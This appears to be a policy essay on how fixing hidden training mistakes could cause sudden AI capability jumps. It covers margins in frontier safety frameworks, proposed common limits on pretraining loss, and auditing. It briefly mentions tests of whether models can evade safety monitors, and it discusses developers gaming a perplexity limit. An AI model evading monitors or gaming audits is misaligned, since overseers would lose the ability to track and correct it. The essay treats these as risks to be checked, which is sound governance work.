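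Capability tests detect the gain, but only once there is a model to test. OpenAI's Astra, for example, already existed when the company restricted work on it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. These rules require safeguards during development for a model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Ideally, OpenAI would have had those safeguards in place before the tests could give this result.

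OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Astra results, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs. The public heard about Astra within days, so outsiders had some warning before its release, but none before the model existed.

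The earliest sign of a fix is an improvement in the loss, which the engineer sees in the first small tests and should see again early in the full run. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, if the developer sets the hyperparameters for each size by a particular recipe. A developer whose models follow such a curve can compare a large run with it long before the run ends.

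| Sign | When it would reveal a pretraining correction | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Never | Developer, sometimes regulators |
| Loss in small tests | About four to five months before the new pretrained model exists | Developer |
| Loss early in the full run | Two to three months before | Developer |
| Capability tests | After pretraining | Developer and invited testers |

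Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is a poor guide to which capabilities the model will have. Pachocki expects new capabilities at a loss of around 0.70 but admits he doesn't know what they will be. Loss also can't be used to anticipate corrections to reinforcement learning. The first sign of those would be higher scores from partly trained models.

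Outsiders see these signs only if the company shares them. OpenAI's November record included an unreleased model, so for once the public could see a gain in pretraining before the product came out.

### Margins in the safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that match safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A sudden gain could take a model past one of these levels between two rounds of tests, so the tests need a safety margin. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and a company tests every three months, the margin has to cover an improvement of about 1.6 times. If fixing a mistake also doubles efficiency in the same quarter, the margin has to cover 3.1 times, or seven and a half months of progress instead of three.

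Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. An improvement of 3.1 times would have fit within either interval, but the high estimate of the hidden overhang, which was tenfold, would have exceeded both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of such documents, lists nine companies whose policies address how often to test.

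Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) relies on dates and judgement instead. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic may make that determination some time after it starts using the model.

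The policy has one threshold for the speed of progress. Anthropic would consider it crossed if capabilities advanced at twice the old rate and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, effective computation normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold. To reach that in a single year, fixing a mistake would have to multiply effective computation by nine on top of normal growth. A fix worth a factor of 2 would produce 18-fold growth, or about 1.3 years of normal progress. If human engineers had found the mistake without much help from AI, the gain wouldn't count toward the threshold.

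Companies and outsiders may also disagree about when such a threshold has been crossed. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argued the same week that Anthropic had already met it, based on METR's study of the previous twelve months. Distinguishing a lasting change in speed from a single jump takes a long record.

Anthropic has also weakened its promise about how it would respond to a surprise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has said that it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.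 Secretly correcting a mistake could give Anthropic such a lead, but clear evidence of the lead would be hard to get, because a competitor might be about to find the same mistake.

OpenAI's safety margin is qualitative. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* promises "appropriate safety margins" and says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It did so with Astra. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is a sensible allowance for serving faults and for better ways of using a finished model, but it helps less with a new pretraining run, which produces a different model. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gave another reason for frequent tests: models could now improve "sometimes without major new training runs".

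Google DeepMind has written most directly about getting advance notice. When it announced its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Under that framework, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready. More recently, Google DeepMind (2025) said it applies safeguards before models reach the critical levels. This is the most useful kind of safety margin here, because it works even if nobody predicts the jump in capability.

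The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), adds "tracked" capability levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Shared limits on loss

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then agree on the next limit.

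A limit of this kind would catch a corrected pretraining mistake that a limit on computation would miss. A reader quoted by thezvi similarly prefers loss to computation, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

The same numerical limit would be hard to apply to every company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than they are. Defenders of the proposal answered that this is easy to adjust for.

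Kaplan mainly objects that a limit on loss ignores the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal notes that such a limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that companies would respond by pretraining smaller models and using more reinforcement learning on them, which might be less safe. Companies would then gain more from finding mistakes in reinforcement learning, and fixing those mistakes wouldn't bring them any closer to the limit.

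Kaplan proposes three measurements in place of a single number: a capability score after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check these measurements, including those for models that outsiders can't use. The proposal would cover corrections at every stage of training, but the capability score would be available later than the loss.

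Companies could also get around a limit on pre-training perplexity by cheating. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the forecasting group AI Futures Project imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words containing that letter. A developer that knew about a reversible mistake could similarly leave it in place to keep measured perplexity above the limit, then fix it later. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. But an auditor who found such a mistake might not be able to tell whether the company had known about it.

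### Discoveries that pile up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues worry more that a limit on loss wouldn't stop research. Companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in their largest models. Theft or a leak could give these methods to somebody who hadn't accepted the limit. And if the developers relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, a company no longer following it could very quickly return to something close to the original trend. Zach Stein-Perlman argues similarly in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and expects that China's theft of these methods would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

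A limit would also give developers time to look for mistakes. Lorica reports Anthropic's point that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train. The chips they had set aside for a large pretraining run would also be free for experiments.

Suppose the limit lasts six months and efficiency would normally have improved sixfold a year. Ordinary research then builds up an unused gain of about 2.4 times. If the developer also finds every mistake in the middle estimate, worth a factor of 2, the total is:

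2.4 × 2 = 4.9

That is more than ten months of progress after a six-month wait. The extra progress is probably closer to four months than four and a half, because the normal rate already includes some corrections. The developer would also have fewer mistakes left to find later. The first large run after the limit could still contain the most damaging mistake, if that mistake gets worse with scale.

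The jump might also come soon after the limit rose. Loss falls gradually during a run, so a developer could train a large model until it almost reached the limit, save it, and resume training once the limit rose. Outsiders would then have weeks of notice instead of the months a new run takes, unless the rules covered partly trained models.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They reply that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. That faster progress may never happen if the limit lasts or if developers raise it gradually. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, a company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back. Pachocki's version would create slightly less overhang than a limit on all capabilities, because companies could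 still improve their models through post-training.

Their reply is convincing if people use the extra time well. When a limit rises on an agreed date, everyone also knows when to expect a jump, which they wouldn't with a secret correction. Theft or a broken promise could still cause a jump without notice.

Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict pretraining research as well. This would slow the search for mistakes, but regulators would struggle to decide what counts as research. Engineers have to fix bugs to keep any training program running, and changing one line of code can be both a routine repair and a large gain in efficiency.

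Raising the limit in small steps might be more practical. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes limits on inputs such as computation, safety gates a company must pass before going further, and speed limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He thinks a lasting slowdown needs all three in sequence. A speed limit suits the problem of hidden mistakes best, because a developer that had stored up a fivefold gain would have to release it in stages.

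### Is the overhang big enough to affect policy?

There is a good case that governments can ignore hidden mistakes. Even the middle estimate equals less than five months of ordinary progress, which governments have to prepare for anyway. Larsen and colleagues want a slowdown because they consider alignment, security and society's preparations inadequate, and those reasons would apply even if training had no bugs. Leicht fears that passing a law could take longer than a generation of models. If so, governments need to legislate faster whether or not developers have mistakes left to fix.

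This argument is probably right about whether to slow AI down, but it is less convincing about how to watch for danger. In the earlier example, a factor-of-2 correction meant that the margin between quarterly tests had to be about two and a half times as wide. A company that retests only when it uses more computation or releases a new model could miss such a gain while its employees were already using the model.

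Better monitoring would also be a small burden compared with a pause. Developers already measure loss in every pretraining run and score their models during reinforcement learning. They could agree to tell auditors whenever either measure improved by much more than they had predicted, and to repeat their safety tests before using the model widely inside the company. The auditors wouldn't need to know whether the cause was a corrected bug, a new method or better data.
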